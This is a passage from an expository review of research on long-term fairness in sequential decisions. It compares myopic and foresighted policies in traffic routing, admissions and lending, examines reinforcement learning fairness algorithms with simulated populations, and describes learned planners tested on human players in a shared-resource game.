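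Hu and Chen show that, under particular market conditions, the new equilibrium leaves some people better off and nobody worse off than the equilibria that employers reach without the rule. Outside those conditions, some people may be worse off. For example, the model's skilled wage falls as good workers become more plentiful, which could hurt those who already had skilled jobs. The result is theoretical and depends on reputation having a strong enough effect on the cost of education.

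### Roads that nobody tries

An operator can also give up short-term utility to gain information. Suppose a known road takes 30 minutes. Another road takes 20 minutes with probability one-quarter and 40 minutes otherwise, so its expected time is 35 minutes. Each driver who wants the fastest trip takes the known road, so nobody learns how long the other one takes.

A trial adds an average of 5 minutes to the first driver's trip and has a one-in-four chance of saving every later driver 10 minutes. By the break-even condition with T = 1, the trial is worthwhile if γ exceeds two-thirds or, without discounting, if there are more than three drivers in total. However, only the later drivers benefit.

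Li and Duan (2025), in *To Analyze and Regulate Human-in-the-loop Learning for Congestion Games*, study this problem with traffic that builds up and clears. According to them, Google Maps and Waze use a myopic policy that directs each driver to the currently fastest road. They measure the damage by the price of anarchy, the worst-case ratio of the long-run cost under this policy to the lowest achievable cost. It is at least

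1/(1 − γ^(1/λ)),

where λ is the chance that a driver arrives in a given time slot. With one driver per slot, this is 20 for γ = 0.95 and 100 for γ = 0.99, and it has no upper limit as γ approaches 1.

In the construction behind this bound, both roads start with the same expected time, so no driver has a reason to switch, and everybody makes a slow trip on the known road forever. Under the best policy, one driver tries the other road and finds that it clears quickly, and later drivers travel in almost no time. The ratio is therefore roughly the discounted number of drivers to one. It is this large because the trial adds no expected time and the discovery saves later drivers a great deal of it.

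Myopic drivers can use the uncertain road too much as well as too little, depending on what they currently believe about it. If they believe it is probably clear, they crowd onto it without considering the delay they cause to those behind them. The best policy would then send some of them down the known road.

The benefit of a trial also depends on how long what it reveals stays true. When Li and Duan let the probability that a road changes condition vary unpredictably, their lower bound on the ratio fell. It fell to 1 with the widest possible variation, because a driver's report is then of little use in predicting the road's future condition.

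Simulations based on weekend traffic data for a route across Shanghai give an estimate of more typical losses. The myopic policy cost over 100 per cent more than the optimum. A policy that showed drivers travel times only when they would otherwise overuse an uncertain road cost at most 20 per cent more, and in theory its cost is always less than twice the optimum. Hiding all information was worse than the myopic policy, costing over 180 per cent more than the optimum.

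Results are less extreme when many drivers set out at once. In *Human-in-the-loop Learning for Dynamic Congestion Games*, Li and Duan (2024) prove that the myopic policy can at least double the long-run cost in this case. It may also prevent drivers from ever correcting a false belief. In one simulation, drivers believed the long-run chance of bad conditions on a road was 66 per cent, when it was actually 45 per cent. They never discovered the error because nobody used the road.

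In simulations based on holiday traffic in Beijing, total travel time under the myopic policy was about 90 per cent above the optimum. Under a mixture of hidden information and random recommendations, it was less than 5 per cent above. In the worst case, this mixture keeps total travel time below 5/4 of the optimum.

Some of this loss comes from drivers ignoring the congestion they cause one another at the time, rather than from a short horizon. Even with the discount factor set to zero, so that only the present mattered, the myopic policy's cost was over 20 per cent above the optimum. At a discount factor of 1 the excess was over 90 per cent, so most of the loss in that case involves the future. The study simulated drivers on real roads, and real drivers might ignore a recommendation or check a second app.

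### The price of fairness over one round and many

An institution that treats a disadvantaged group more generously often earns less in the current round. Several researchers have asked whether this loss disappears once the group has had time to respond.

*Policy Fairness and Unknown Bias Dynamics in Sequential Allocations* (Segal, George and Dimitrakakis, 2023) models a college that wants as many successful students as possible. It admits 15 per cent of applicants each year, and 30 per cent of applicants belong to a disadvantaged group. The two groups are equally able, but societal bias multiplies the disadvantaged group's chances of success by a factor s. In one version, s depends on role models. It is 0.7 if the college admitted nobody from the group the year before, and 1 if it admitted the group at the same rate as applicants overall.

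At s = 0.7, the best disadvantaged applicant has a 70 per cent chance of success. The college can fill all its places with advantaged applicants whose chances are at least 79 per cent. A myopic college therefore admits nobody from the disadvantaged group, and s stays at 0.7. For 1,000 applicants, the model's equations give these results:

| | Places for advantaged / disadvantaged group | Successful students |
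|---|---|---|
| Staying put, every year | 150 / 0 | 133.9 |
| First year of equal admission rates | 105 / 45 | 126.3 |
| Every later year | 105 / 45 | 138.8 |

Under the break-even condition, this one-year sacrifice is worthwhile when γ exceeds about 0.61. Lowering the cut-off by only a point or two would not help, because no disadvantaged applicants are close enough to it to be admitted.

The better state is also fragile. If s slipped to 0.99, a myopic college using one cut-off for everyone would admit only 14.4 per cent of disadvantaged applicants. That would lower s to 0.988, and s would keep falling over the following years until it was back at 0.7. The college has to respond to each setback, but if it does so early, it does not have to make the full sacrifice again.

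Segal and colleagues computed the best policy for each of a range of discount factors and measured the results over one year and over 150 years. Higher discount factors reduced bias over both periods. They led to fewer successful students over one year but more over 150, though the gain was at most a few per cent. Yin and colleagues had found that long-term fairness constraints led their learner to accept early losses. Segal and colleagues show that giving more weight to future rewards can have the same effect without any fairness constraint.

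The right sacrifice depends on the cause of the bias. In another version of the model, bias falls when admitted students from the disadvantaged group do well compared with others, which reduces stigma. The best policy then sets a *higher* bar for that group. A college that mistook one version for the other would give up short-term utility and make the bias worse. With a discount factor of only 0.2, the college gives future utility little weight. The best policy in both versions then admits nobody from the group when bias is severe, because the recovery would come too late to matter.

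Jabbari and Wang (2026) prove more general results in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*. They define the price of fairness as the largest share of the best possible profit that a lender can lose by following a fairness rule. Their rule limits the gap between the groups' mean scores after the lender has made its decisions.

Over a single round, the price can approach 1, meaning that nearly all profit disappears, even when the groups are almost identical. Suppose two groups of 100 people differ in only two members. In group A, one of the two has a score of 700 and the other has 500, while in group B both have 600. Only a loan to the person with 700 would be profitable. The groups have the same mean score, but that loan would be expected to raise group A's mean, so a rule that allows no gap between the means would force the lender to refuse it.

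Over many rounds, the price can fall close to zero. Jabbari and Wang's lender invests in people whose scores a loan would raise on average, including some on whom it expects to lose money at first. Their scores climb until nearly all of them reach the maximum. The gap between the groups narrows because nobody can rise further, and the lender then earns the highest possible profit in each round. Jabbari and Wang describe the early loss as a "down payment". The result relies on several assumptions:

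- No loan is profitable for the lender while lowering the borrower's expected score.
- Scores have a maximum, and the people the lender invests in drift towards it.
- In the main version, these people very rarely default.
- The lender can absorb the early losses.
- The lender never lends to people who would be both unprofitable and likely to lose points, and the fairness rule tolerates the gap this leaves.

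The third assumption is strong. If borrowers default 1 per cent of the time, lending to them loses money only if a default costs more than 99 times what a repaid loan earns. A second version of the theorem needs much weaker assumptions about default, but the lender must give each person many loans before updating their score.

Jabbari and Wang also add up profits without discounting and let the number of rounds grow without limit, so any loss that lasts for a fixed time becomes a negligible share of the total. The theorem shows that the better state exists and that a simple policy reaches it, but not that a lender with an ordinary discount factor would want to accept the short-term losses needed to reach it.

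Their simulation suggests the result may extend beyond these conditions. It followed a million people over 100 rounds, with repayment chances that violated one of the theorem's assumptions. The investment policy still produced a smaller gap and more total profit than a myopic policy. However, the scores were artificial, and the simulation kept the ceiling that makes the groups converge.

Valdrighi and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether, after one round of responses, a fairer policy can be better for one side without being worse for the other. They let a lender choose how much weight to put on fairness, from 0 to 1, and compare two ideas of fairness. Rawlsian fairness improves the worse-off group's position and never lowers either group's acceptance rate. Egalitarian fairness narrows the gap between the groups, if necessary by refusing more people from the better-off group.

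Under Rawlsian fairness, giving fairness some positive weight is better than giving it none if a loan makes marginal borrowers better customers later. In simulations with American credit scores, a default always lowered a borrower's score by 150 points, and the researchers varied how much repayment raised it.

| Gain from repayment | Fairness weights that are too low | Cut-off for Black applicants at the lowest sensible weight |
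|---|---|---|
| 37.5 points | below 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 points | below 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 points | below 0.27 | about 550 |

With no weight on fairness, the cut-off was about 655. The cut-off for white applicants did not change. For every weight that was too low, a higher weight would have helped the lender or the worse-off group without harming the other.

Under egalitarian fairness, however, the trade-off remained. With a 75-point gain, the lender's loss was lowest when it ignored fairness altogether. Lending to more Black applicants still helped the lender, but it lost more by refusing creditworthy white applicants, who were the majority.

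These comparisons of r_L with r_H cover only the population after it has responded, and leave out the r_I term in the break-even condition. The omitted loss is tiny for a small change in the cut-off, because the extra applicants nearly break even, but it could be substantial for a drop of about 100 points. The table therefore does not show that a lender would profit overall.

Fairness continues to reduce utility in other simulations. In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023), a short-term profit-maximising policy accumulated the most utility under every pattern of response tested, but left high levels of unfairness and inequality. A policy designed for long-term fairness accumulated less, though its total was still positive. Policies that strictly enforced fairness in each round lost money. Because the long-term policy aimed at equal opportunity, the comparison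 does not rule out that a policy aimed at long-term profit would have earned more than the short-term one.

*Simulating Eutopia* (2026) also reports a modest loss of utility. Agents that considered their effect on the population produced more equal results in the long run, and only the objective that directly rewarded equality of outcome closed the wealth gap. Agents that maximised profit and agents that enforced equal opportunity in each decision both did long-term harm.

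In the studies where the trade-off disappears, the disadvantaged group's improvement directly raises the operator's own results, and this gives the operator its only financial reason to invest. A ceiling also stops the advantaged group from moving further ahead. Without that ceiling, lending that helps everybody can make a lender richer and leave the gap as wide as before.

### Who bears the interim cost

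The break-even condition adds up gains and losses as if they all went to one operator. In practice they often go to different people.

In the college example, 45 advantaged applicants lose their places in the first year. About 37 of them would have succeeded, compared with about 29 of the 45 disadvantaged students who replace them. Without discounting, the college makes up its loss within two years, but the applicants it turned away do not get their places back. The consequences are harsher in Hu and Chen's model, where anyone who fails to enter the temporary market is permanently excluded from skilled work. If the number of entry places is fixed, equal hiring rates therefore do lifelong harm to some members of the advantaged group.

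The policy may also harm the people it is meant to help. Jabbari and Wang's main investment policy stops lending to anyone who defaults once, even though the lender made the loans knowing that some borrowers would default. The price of fairness includes the lender's loss on that loan but not the harm to the borrower.

Operators will therefore tend to invest too little when they bear the loss and others gain, as drivers do on an untried road, but may invest too readily when somebody else bears the loss. For example, a bank with a government guarantee against defaults could find lending to a poor pool worthwhile at almost any discount factor, while its borrowers are left with the bad debts. r_I would have to include the borrowers' losses as well as the bank's to show whether such a sacrifice is worthwhile for everybody.

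## How reinforcement learning finds the sacrifice during deployment

To apply the break-even condition, an operator has to know how the population will respond, but it usually doesn't at first. Yin and colleagues focused on this problem in their 2023 study. They developed one algorithm with a proof, adapted another without one, and tested both on simulated populations.

### A total with a floor

In their experiments, the learner sets an acceptance cut-off for each of two groups in every round. The loss L and the disparity D both lie between 0 and 1, and so do the reward r = 1 − L and the fairness score g = 1 − D. Over an episode of H rounds, the problem is to

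maximise E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ g(sₜ, aₜ)] ≥ c̃,

where c̃ is the lowest acceptable fairness total. There is no discount factor. Every round up to H counts equally and later rounds do not count at all, so a sacrifice has to pay for itself before the episode ends.

The disparity D can depend on the decisions, as in demographic parity, where D is half the squared difference between the groups' acceptance rates. It can also depend on the population itself, for instance on the difference between the groups' qualification rates. A myopic policy cannot optimise for equal qualification rates, because today's decisions change those rates only in later rounds.

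A floor on a total allows severe unfairness early in an episode. Suppose an episode has H = 100 rounds and the floor is 95. The learner could accept everyone in one group and nobody in the other for ten rounds, which lowers the total by 10 × 0.5 = 5, and then treat the groups equally for the remaining 90. Gohar and colleagues describe a different definition, return parity, which compares only the groups' total rewards, so a later advantage can cancel an earlier harm. Yin and colleagues' definition prevents such cancellation within an episode, but people who applied in the first ten rounds may gain nothing from the 90 fair ones.

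### L-UCBFair, step by step

The algorithm with a proof, L-UCBFair, learns over K episodes. A feature map φ(s, a) describes each combination of population and cut-offs by d numbers. In each episode, the algorithm does the following:

1. **Estimate values.** It works back from the last round, using least squares on the data from earlier episodes. The target is the round's reward plus the estimated value of the next state, and the fit is a weighted sum of the features. It estimates the long-term fairness score separately in the same way.
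2. **Add an exploration bonus.** The bonus is large for combinations unlike those it has already tried. If the features simply marked which of d cases applied, the bonus for a case with n earlier trials would be β/√(n + 1), where β is a constant.
3. **Sample the cut-offs.** It divides the possible pairs of cut-offs into M regions and scores each region by its estimated reward plus ν times its estimated fairness. It draws a region at random, with better odds for higher scores, and then draws a pair of cut-offs at random from within that region.
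4. **Adjust the multiplier.** If the estimated fairness total is below the floor, it raises ν, so fairness counts for more in the next episode. If the total is above the floor, it lowers ν, though never below zero.

The earlier lending example, in which people copy whoever is doing better, shows what such a learner has to discover. The borrowers' payoffs are the same, but there is now only one group, in which 60 per cent are qualified, and the lender's reward is the share of all applicants who are both qualified and accepted. The table compares two fixed rules.

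| Round | Accept everybody: qualified | Reward | Cut-off of 0.5: qualified | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.60 | 60% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 53% | 0.53 | 66% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 46% | 0.46 | 72% | 0.54 |
| 4 | 39% | 0.39 | 77% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 33% | 0.33 | 82% | 0.61 |
| Long run | 0% | 0 | 100% | 0.75 |

When the lender accepts everybody, unqualified people do better than qualified ones, so qualification eventually disappears. The stricter rule has the higher total from the fourth round on. Its first-round reward is 0.15 lower, so L-UCBFair would come to choose it once its estimated value for a 66 per cent pool was more than 0.15 above that for a 53 per cent pool.

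### What the guarantee covers

Yin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both the regret and the total shortfall in fairness grow no faster than

H²√(d³K),

apart from constants and logarithms. Here H is the number of rounds in an episode, K is the number of episodes and d is the number of features. Since the total grows with the square root of K, the average per episode shrinks, and four times as many episodes halve it.

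This regret compares what the learner earned with what the best policy would have earned on the populations that policy would itself have produced. It is more demanding than the regret in the theory of retraining. The invented bank that refused everybody at 20 per cent had no regret under that theory, because the comparison held its pool fixed. A learner with little regret in the stricter sense must have found any sacrifice whose gains exceed its losses within an episode.

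This may take a long time. In the experiments, a neural network with 64 outputs supplied the features, so d is 64. If the constants and logarithms are set to 1, the bound on the average regret per round is H√(d³/K). For H = 100 and K = 2,000, this is about 1,145, far above the maximum reward of 1 per round. The bound falls below 1 only after about 2.6 billion episodes. Learners often do much better than this worst-case bound, but evidence that they do so in a reasonable time has to come from experiments.

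The fairness guarantee also applies to the total shortfall across episodes, so a surplus in one episode can offset a shortfall in another. This is reasonable for repeated runs of a simulation but harder to defend if each episode contains a different generation of applicants.

The proof assumes a linear Markov decision process, in which the reward, the fairness score and the probability of each next state are all linear in the features. If transitions are deterministic, such a model with 64 features can represent at most 64 different next states. The simulated populations evolve by the replicator equation, which gives a different next state for almost every combination of qualification rates and cut-offs. The assumption can therefore hold only approximately, even in the simulations.

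The researchers trained L-UCBFair's feature map before deployment, using 100,000 samples from a policy that acted at random. They trained it to predict the reward and the fairness score but not the next state, and they acknowledge that they assumed the remaining linearity.

### R-TD3 and its moving weight

The other algorithm, R-TD3, drops the proof and these assumptions. It applies TD3, a standard deep reinforcement learning method in which neural networks estimate the value of actions and another network learns to choose good ones. Instead of enforcing a floor on fairness, it minimises the expected sum of

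(1 − λ_τ)L + λ_τD, with λ_τ = τ/H,

where τ is the number of the round. At the start, nearly all the weight is on the loss. Halfway through, the loss and the disparity count equally, and in the last round only the disparity counts. Yin and colleagues chose this schedule because strict fairness rules in every round can lead to bad equilibria, so they wanted to relax the rules early and tighten them later.

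Under this schedule, the loss in a 100-round episode has a weight of 0.95 in round 5 and 0.05 in round 95, so reward given up in round 5 counts nineteen times as much as reward gained in round 95. R-TD3 therefore has a weaker incentive than L-UCBFair to give up early reward for a slow recovery that only increases later reward. It has a stronger incentive when the recovery also brings the groups closer together.

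### Where the policies took the population

The experiments used two groups whose members copy successful people in their own group. In the synthetic version, scores followed the same bell curves in both groups. A second version used the Adult dataset of census records, with sex as the group and an income above $50,000 as the qualification. These records supplied realistic scores, but how people responded to decisions was still assumed.

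Yin and colleagues compared their learners with policies that minimised only the current round's loss, measured either as the average loss or as the loss of the worse-off group. Each type had a version that gave half its weight to disparity. Episodes lasted 100 rounds on synthetic data and 150 on the Adult data, where one comparison ran every policy from the same 16 starting states.

| Data | What the reward counts | Short-term policies | Reinforcement learning |
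|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Qualified people accepted | Low qualification in both groups | High qualification in both groups |
| Adult | Qualified people accepted | Unequal qualification, lower long-term reward | High qualification in both groups |
| Synthetic | The same, plus 0.8 for unqualified people refused | Stuck short of full qualification | R-TD3 generally closer to full qualification |
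| Adult | The same, plus 0.8 for unqualified people refused | Similar to R-TD3 | No clear benefit from R-TD3 |

The first row supports the hypothesis most clearly. The learners gave up reward that the short-term policies collected, and reached a population in which they could collect more. In some states, L-UCBFair's immediate reward was lower than a greedy policy's by up to about 0.1. Demographic parity cannot explain this gap, since accepting everybody also satisfies parity. But some of the gap may come from the random choice of cut-offs rather than from a deliberate sacrifice.

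Both learners could also pursue equal qualification rates directly. They brought the groups' rates together at a high level, and R-TD3 had the lower average loss.

### A baseline that accepts everybody

The first two rows of the table depend on an unusual reward, which counts the qualified people the policy accepts but does not penalise it for accepting unqualified people. Accepting everybody is therefore the best choice in any single round, and it also gives perfect demographic parity. But under the assumed response, higher acceptance rates lower qualification, so this choice is very harmful later.

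Few institutions have such a reward. In the lending example, suppose a bank gained 1 on a good loan and lost 1 on a bad one. With 60 per cent of the pool qualified, it would choose a cut-off of 0.4 instead of accepting everybody. Qualification would then rise to 80 per cent and settle there, even if the bank had no foresight. The collapse to zero therefore comes as much from ignoring mistakes as from a short horizon.

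Foresight can still help this bank. At 80 per cent, it earns 0.64 per applicant with a cut-off of 0.2. Raising the cut-off to 0.3 would at first cost it only 0.01 per applicant, and the pool would then move towards full qualification, where the bank would earn 0.91. It would have to keep the stricter cut-off, because a myopic bank would accept everybody once the pool was fully qualified, and qualification would then fall again.

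In the third row of the table, which resembles this case, the reward includes correct refusals. R-TD3 still usually moved the synthetic population closer to full qualification than the short-term policies did, but this advantage disappeared on the Adult data. Yin and colleagues call the Adult outcome a negative result and a risk for real deployments. The support for their hypothesis is therefore strong when the short-term goal is badly chosen, but mixed when it is more sensible.

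The short-term policies also seem to have been weak optimisers on the Adult data. When the reward counts only qualified people accepted, the myopic policy with a fairness term would score best by accepting everybody, which would make the disparity zero. Yet its disparity reached about 0.073 in some states, which by the paper's formula means that the groups' acceptance rates differed by 38 percentage points. The researchers used simple gradient descent to find the policy, and the search probably stopped short of the best choice. Some of the learners' advantage may therefore come from solving the present round better rather than from looking ahead.

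It would also be useful to compare reinforcement learning with a simple rule that is stricter or more generous than the short-term optimum. In the lending example, a constant cut-off of 0.5 escapes the collapse without learning. The investment policies of Jabbari and Wang are also simple rules that need only the lender's expected profit on each person and the expected change in that person's score. A lender that can estimate both may not need reinforcement learning. Yin and colleagues' experiments compare learning with myopic policies, so they cannot show how much learning improves on such a rule.

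### A society does not restart

The simulation began each training episode from randomly chosen qualification rates, so the learner encountered well-qualified populations before it had learned to produce one. Each restart also erased the damage from earlier mistakes.

Suppose the lender in the example accepts everybody for one episode of 100 rounds, starting from 60 per cent qualified. About one person in a trillion would be qualified at the end. With a cut-off of 0.5, the rate would take another 101 rounds to return to 60 per cent, and it would stay below 1 per cent for the first 82. During those 82 rounds the reward would be close to zero under any cut-off, so the learner would have almost nothing to learn from. In a real population of this kind, there would be no qualified people left to copy and the rate would never recover, whereas the simulation starts the next episode from a different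 rate.

The formal problem allows each episode to begin in any state, including the one where the last episode ended, so random restarts are not required. But the benchmark begins in the same state as the learner. A learner that has ruined its population would have little regret afterwards, because even the best policy could achieve little from that state within H rounds.

Live learning also takes far too long at this scale. R-TD3 trained for 200,000 steps, each of which is one round for a whole population. At one round a month, that is more than 16,000 years. The random trials behind L-UCBFair's feature map would take another 8,000 years. An operator with many branches or cities could run trials in parallel, but only if their populations responded alike and did not affect one another.

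The lending simulator in *Simulating Eutopia* runs without restarts, so people's wealth and past applications carry over from episode to episode. Past approvals make a group more likely to apply again. The paper compares an ordinary policy-gradient learner, which adjusts its policy in the direction that raised past rewards, with a version that also accounts for how the policy changes the population. Each trained for 1,000 episodes and then ran for another 3,000.

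The ordinary learner ended up approving nearly everybody under most objectives. When both learners pursued profit alone, the ordinary learner earned about 1.1 million and the population-aware version earned 7.5 million. This suggests that a long horizon is not enough if a learner overlooks how people will respond to its policy. However, the ordinary learner also seems to have failed at the short-term problem, since refusing bad risks raises profit immediately in this simulator. Each applicant's chance of default was also fixed, so the population could not become stuck at a low level of qualification. The experiment therefore tests learning without restarts more than escape from a harmful equilibrium.

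The simulator's developers argue against experimenting on real borrowers, because measuring long-term harm to a group would mean deploying rules that the lender expects to fail. They consider this ethically indefensible and incompatible with fair-lending regulations.

### Planning from an estimated response

An operator can avoid much of the trial and error if it can estimate people's responses first. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* takes this route, and criticises reinforcement learning for needing large amounts of data and repeated deployments. Its method has four steps:

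1. Estimate, or assume, the odds that a person's credit score changes in a given way, depending on the score, the group, the decision and whether the person would repay.
2. For any lending policy, use these odds to calculate how each group's scores move from round to round.
3. Consider only policies under which people can eventually move from any score to any other, without a fixed cycle. Each group then has exactly one long-run distribution of scores, whatever its starting point.
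4. Among these policies, search for the one whose long-run distribution best meets the chosen goal, such as the highest profit with nearly equal opportunity.

The third step rules out traps under the chosen policy, because the system has only one equilibrium. If the search shows that no policy meets the goal, the operator knows before making decisions about anyone that no learner could meet it under the same response.

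This approach needs much less data than Yin and colleagues' because each person counts as an observation. Yin and colleagues treat the whole population as the state, so a full round of lending yields only one observation. The simulation used four score bands, two groups, two decisions and two outcomes, which gives 32 cases to estimate, and a large lender might see thousands of people in many of them.

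This economy depends on the strong assumption that a person's score responds only to that person's own circumstances and treatment. The assumption fails in Coate and Loury's model, where people decide whether to qualify by looking at how the employer treats their group, and in the replicator model, where they copy one another. Individual records would not reveal either response if the lender had always used the same rule. The researchers also warn that few suitable datasets follow people over time, and that relying on expert knowledge to assume how people respond can lead to confirmation bias.

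This kind of planning optimises the long-run state and ignores the transition to it. In terms of the break-even condition, it maximises r_H without considering r_I or T. In simulations from ten random initial score distributions, the chosen policy always led to the same long-run state, but the researchers acknowledge that the transition may be unfair in the short term.

Even when the response was known, the long-term policy earned slightly less than the short-term profit-maximising one, so the bank did not recover the profit it had given up for fairness.

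The same simulations show that a short trial can mislead. One policy was designed to raise repayment ability as far as possible without losing money in the long run. For about the first 40 rounds it was less unfair than the policy designed for equal opportunity, so a 30-round trial would have favoured it, but after that it became highly unfair.

### Fairness during the transition

Yin and colleagues let a learner be unfair for a while if its total unfairness stays within the limit, but the law may not allow this. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Lear and Zhang, 2024) therefore separates the requirements of short-term and long-term fairness. Short-term fairness concerns recent decisions and should hold throughout training and use. Long-term fairness concerns the population and means that the groups end up with the same distribution of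 features, such as credit scores.

Their algorithm, F-PPO, handles the two differently. For short-term fairness in lending, it looks at the last 300 time steps. If reversing the current decision would make this window fairer, and the policy was nearly indifferent between accepting and refusing, the algorithm reverses it. For long-term fairness, it measures the distance between the groups' score distributions and adjusts how strongly the learner favours an action:

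- If recent decisions are fair and the distance shrinks, the action gets extra credit.
- If recent decisions are unfair and the distance grows, the action gets a penalty.
- If the two requirements conflict, nothing changes.

In the loan simulation, F-PPO kept short-term unfairness below 0.1. It also had the smallest gap between the groups' credit scores, and that gap continued to shrink. An earlier method, A-PPO, included a conventional fairness measure in the long-term objective. Its recent decisions were about as fair as F-PPO's, but the credit gap grew. A long horizon therefore did not narrow the gap when the learner was maximising the wrong measure of fairness.

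All the methods earned similar rewards in that simulation, so it offers little evidence about large sacrifices. Hu and colleagues found clearer trade-offs in a simulation of vaccine allocation during an epidemic. F-PPO produced the most equal health outcomes between two communities, but a simple rule of vaccinating the person with the most infected neighbours kept more people healthy overall.

F-PPO does not completely solve the problem of fairness during learning either. In the loan case, it makes no fairness corrections during the first 17 training iterations, because early corrections could disrupt learning. This affected nobody, since Hu and colleagues trained the policy in a simulator before testing it. If the policy had been trained on real applicants, the first ones would have been assessed without those corrections.

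### People missing from the data

These methods generally assume that the learner can measure fairness, which is difficult when the outcomes of refused applicants are missing. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that these missing outcomes can badly mislead a learner. If a lender checks equal opportunity only among applicants it accepted, the acceptance rate of qualified people is 100 per cent in both groups by definition. The measured disparity is always zero, so penalising it has no effect.

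The SELLF algorithm uses a second model to predict the missing outcomes of people the policy refuses. It also encourages the policy to accept some people who resemble them, because the predictions would otherwise be unreliable. The guarantee requires that everyone with a chance of refusal also had some chance of acceptance under an earlier policy. Accepting these extra borrowers is exploration during deployment, and some of them will default.

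The researchers tested it in a lending simulation where a repaid loan earned 0.2 and a default cost 0.8. Training took 500,000 steps of one applicant each, which is far less experience than 500,000 rounds with a whole population. Every lender started the test with funds of 1,000.

| Method | Actual disparity | Average funds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning for profit | 0.38 | 1,625 |
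| A-PPO, fairness measured on accepted applicants | 0.37 | 1,627 |
| A-PPO, with everyone's true outcome | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 |
| SELLF, no acceptance when its probability is below 25% | 0.05 | 1,326 |

SELLF removed most of the disparity, but its average gain over the starting funds was only about 40 per cent of the profit-seeking lender's. Valdrighi and colleagues let repayment raise a borrower's score and default lower it, so lending could serve, to some extent, as an investment in the population. This did not make SELLF more profitable than the profit-seeking lender over the test's 10,000 steps.

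A lender may be able to limit its exploration without losing much fairness. The version in the last row of the table refuses applicants outright when the policy gives them less than a 25 per cent chance of acceptance, and it was nearly as fair as full SELLF. This may not hold in other settings. In a simulation of school admissions, the same restriction left disparity at 0.14, against 0.15 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.12 for full SELLF.

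A lender that explores only among applicants cannot reach people who no longer apply. In *Simulating Eutopia*, population-aware lenders that pursued equal opportunity left 15 to 26 per cent of each group without a loan. The share of women who received a loan in an episode peaked at 5 to 7 per cent and then fell, in one case to 1.8 per cent, as women gradually stopped applying. That lender still met its fairness target because the target compared acceptance rates only among applicants.

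## Learned planners tested on groups of people

The learners that gave up early reward did so in simulations, where researchers had to assume how people respond. Some research groups have also tested learned policies on people. In these experiments the learner is a planner, an agent that tries to improve a group's result by setting rules, allocations or payments, or by giving advice. It trains on simulated people and stops learning before it manages paid volunteers in a game.

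### A pool that players can drain

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, designed a game in which four players depend on a shared pool of 200 units. Each round has three steps:

1. The planner divides the pool among the players.
2. Each player returns some of this allocation and keeps the rest as earnings.
3. The returned units grow by 40 per cent and go back into the pool, which never holds more than 200.

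If the pool empties, it cannot recover and the game ends. Otherwise the game continues for a number of rounds that the players do not know in advance.

The pool stays level if everyone keeps about 29 per cent of each allocation, because the remaining 71 per cent grows back to the full amount. Starting from a full pool, the group then earns about 57 units a round for as long as the game lasts. If everyone keeps everything, the group earns 200 units once. By the fourth round, the group has earned more in total by keeping 29 per cent, but each player is still tempted to keep more because, under equal sharing, a returned unit grows to 1.4 and only 0.35 of that comes back to that player in the next round.

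The researchers' own allocation rules all came from one formula:

eᵢ = w·R/4 + (1 − w)·R·cᵢ/C

Here eᵢ is player i's allocation, R is the current pool, cᵢ is what that player returned in the previous round, and C is what all four returned. The weight w sets how equal the allocation is. Suppose that the players each receive 50 units and return 40, 30, 10 and 0. The pool then holds 112 units, and three versions of the formula divide it as follows:

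| Rule | w | Next allocations |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 28, 28, 28, 28 |
| Mixed | 0.5 | 42, 35, 21, 14 |
| Proportional | 0 | 56, 42, 14, 0 |

Equal sharing lets the fourth player free-ride on the others, while proportional sharing excludes that player permanently, because someone who receives nothing has nothing to return.

A planner that maximised only the current round's earnings would do worse than any of these rules, because it would give the whole pool to whoever keeps the largest share. With 100 units in the pool, a player who keeps everything earns 100 now and ends the game, while a player who keeps 20 per cent earns 20 and brings the pool to 112. Any planner that sustains the pool therefore gives up some of the current round's earnings.

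### Training on copies of human players

Koster and colleagues recorded 537 games in which people played under random allocations, various versions of the formula, and early learned planners. They then trained neural networks to imitate the players. Each network takes in the current offers, everyone's last contributions and the size of the pool, and predicts what share a player would return. It also has a memory, so its predictions can depend on the history of the game.

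The planner was trained on groups of four such copies to maximise the players' total earnings over 40 rounds. Training took 500,000 updates, each on a batch of 256 simulated games, far more games than any laboratory could run with people.

In Experiment 1, 640 new participants played in 160 groups, with 40 groups under each planner.

| Planner | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Those with all four players still active |
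|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | all |
| Mixed | 30% | all |
| Proportional | 60% | none |
| Learned | 65% | 55% |

Total earnings under the learned planner were about 150 per cent higher than under proportional sharing, the best of the three formulas. Earnings were also more equal, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4 under proportional sharing. The coefficient is 0 when everybody earns the same and approaches 1 when one person earns everything. Equal and mixed sharing had even lower coefficients, about 0.1, but only because everybody earned little.

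The learned planner's pools did not last significantly longer than those under proportional sharing, but the number of people who stayed in the game differed more clearly. When the pool was low, the planner gave more to players who returned a lot, and it shared more equally as the pool filled. When players returned nothing, it usually excluded them for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. Larger offers tended to come just before larger contributions, which Koster and colleagues interpret as the planner coaxing players back into the game.

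The experiment supports the idea that a learner can find a policy that sustains cooperation among real people. It does not isolate the effect of a long horizon, because none of the hand-written rules was a myopic optimiser.

### A simple rule that works about as well

After studying the learned policy, the researchers wrote a rule that approximates it. It uses the same formula but lets the weight depend on the pool:

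w = (R/200)²²

The rule shares a full pool equally. The weight on equal sharing drops to 32 per cent at 190 units, 10 per cent at 180 and less than 1 per cent at 160. A player who returned nothing in the previous round would therefore receive about 15 units from a pool of 190, four from a pool of 180, and less than one from a pool of 160. Players can return only whole units, so a player offered less than one cannot start returning units again.

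The researchers chose the exponent of 22 by trying many values on the simulated players. The best rules let reliable contributors rebuild the pool first, because excluded players could not participate properly if they returned to very small allocations. The excluded players bear much of the loss in the meantime, since they earn little or nothing while the pool recovers.

In Experiment 2, with 40 groups per planner, the simple rule and the learned planner both produced higher earnings than proportional sharing, with no significant difference between the two. The simple rule led to more equal outcomes than either of the others. Simulations had predicted its success, even though the simulated players' training data included no games played under that rule.

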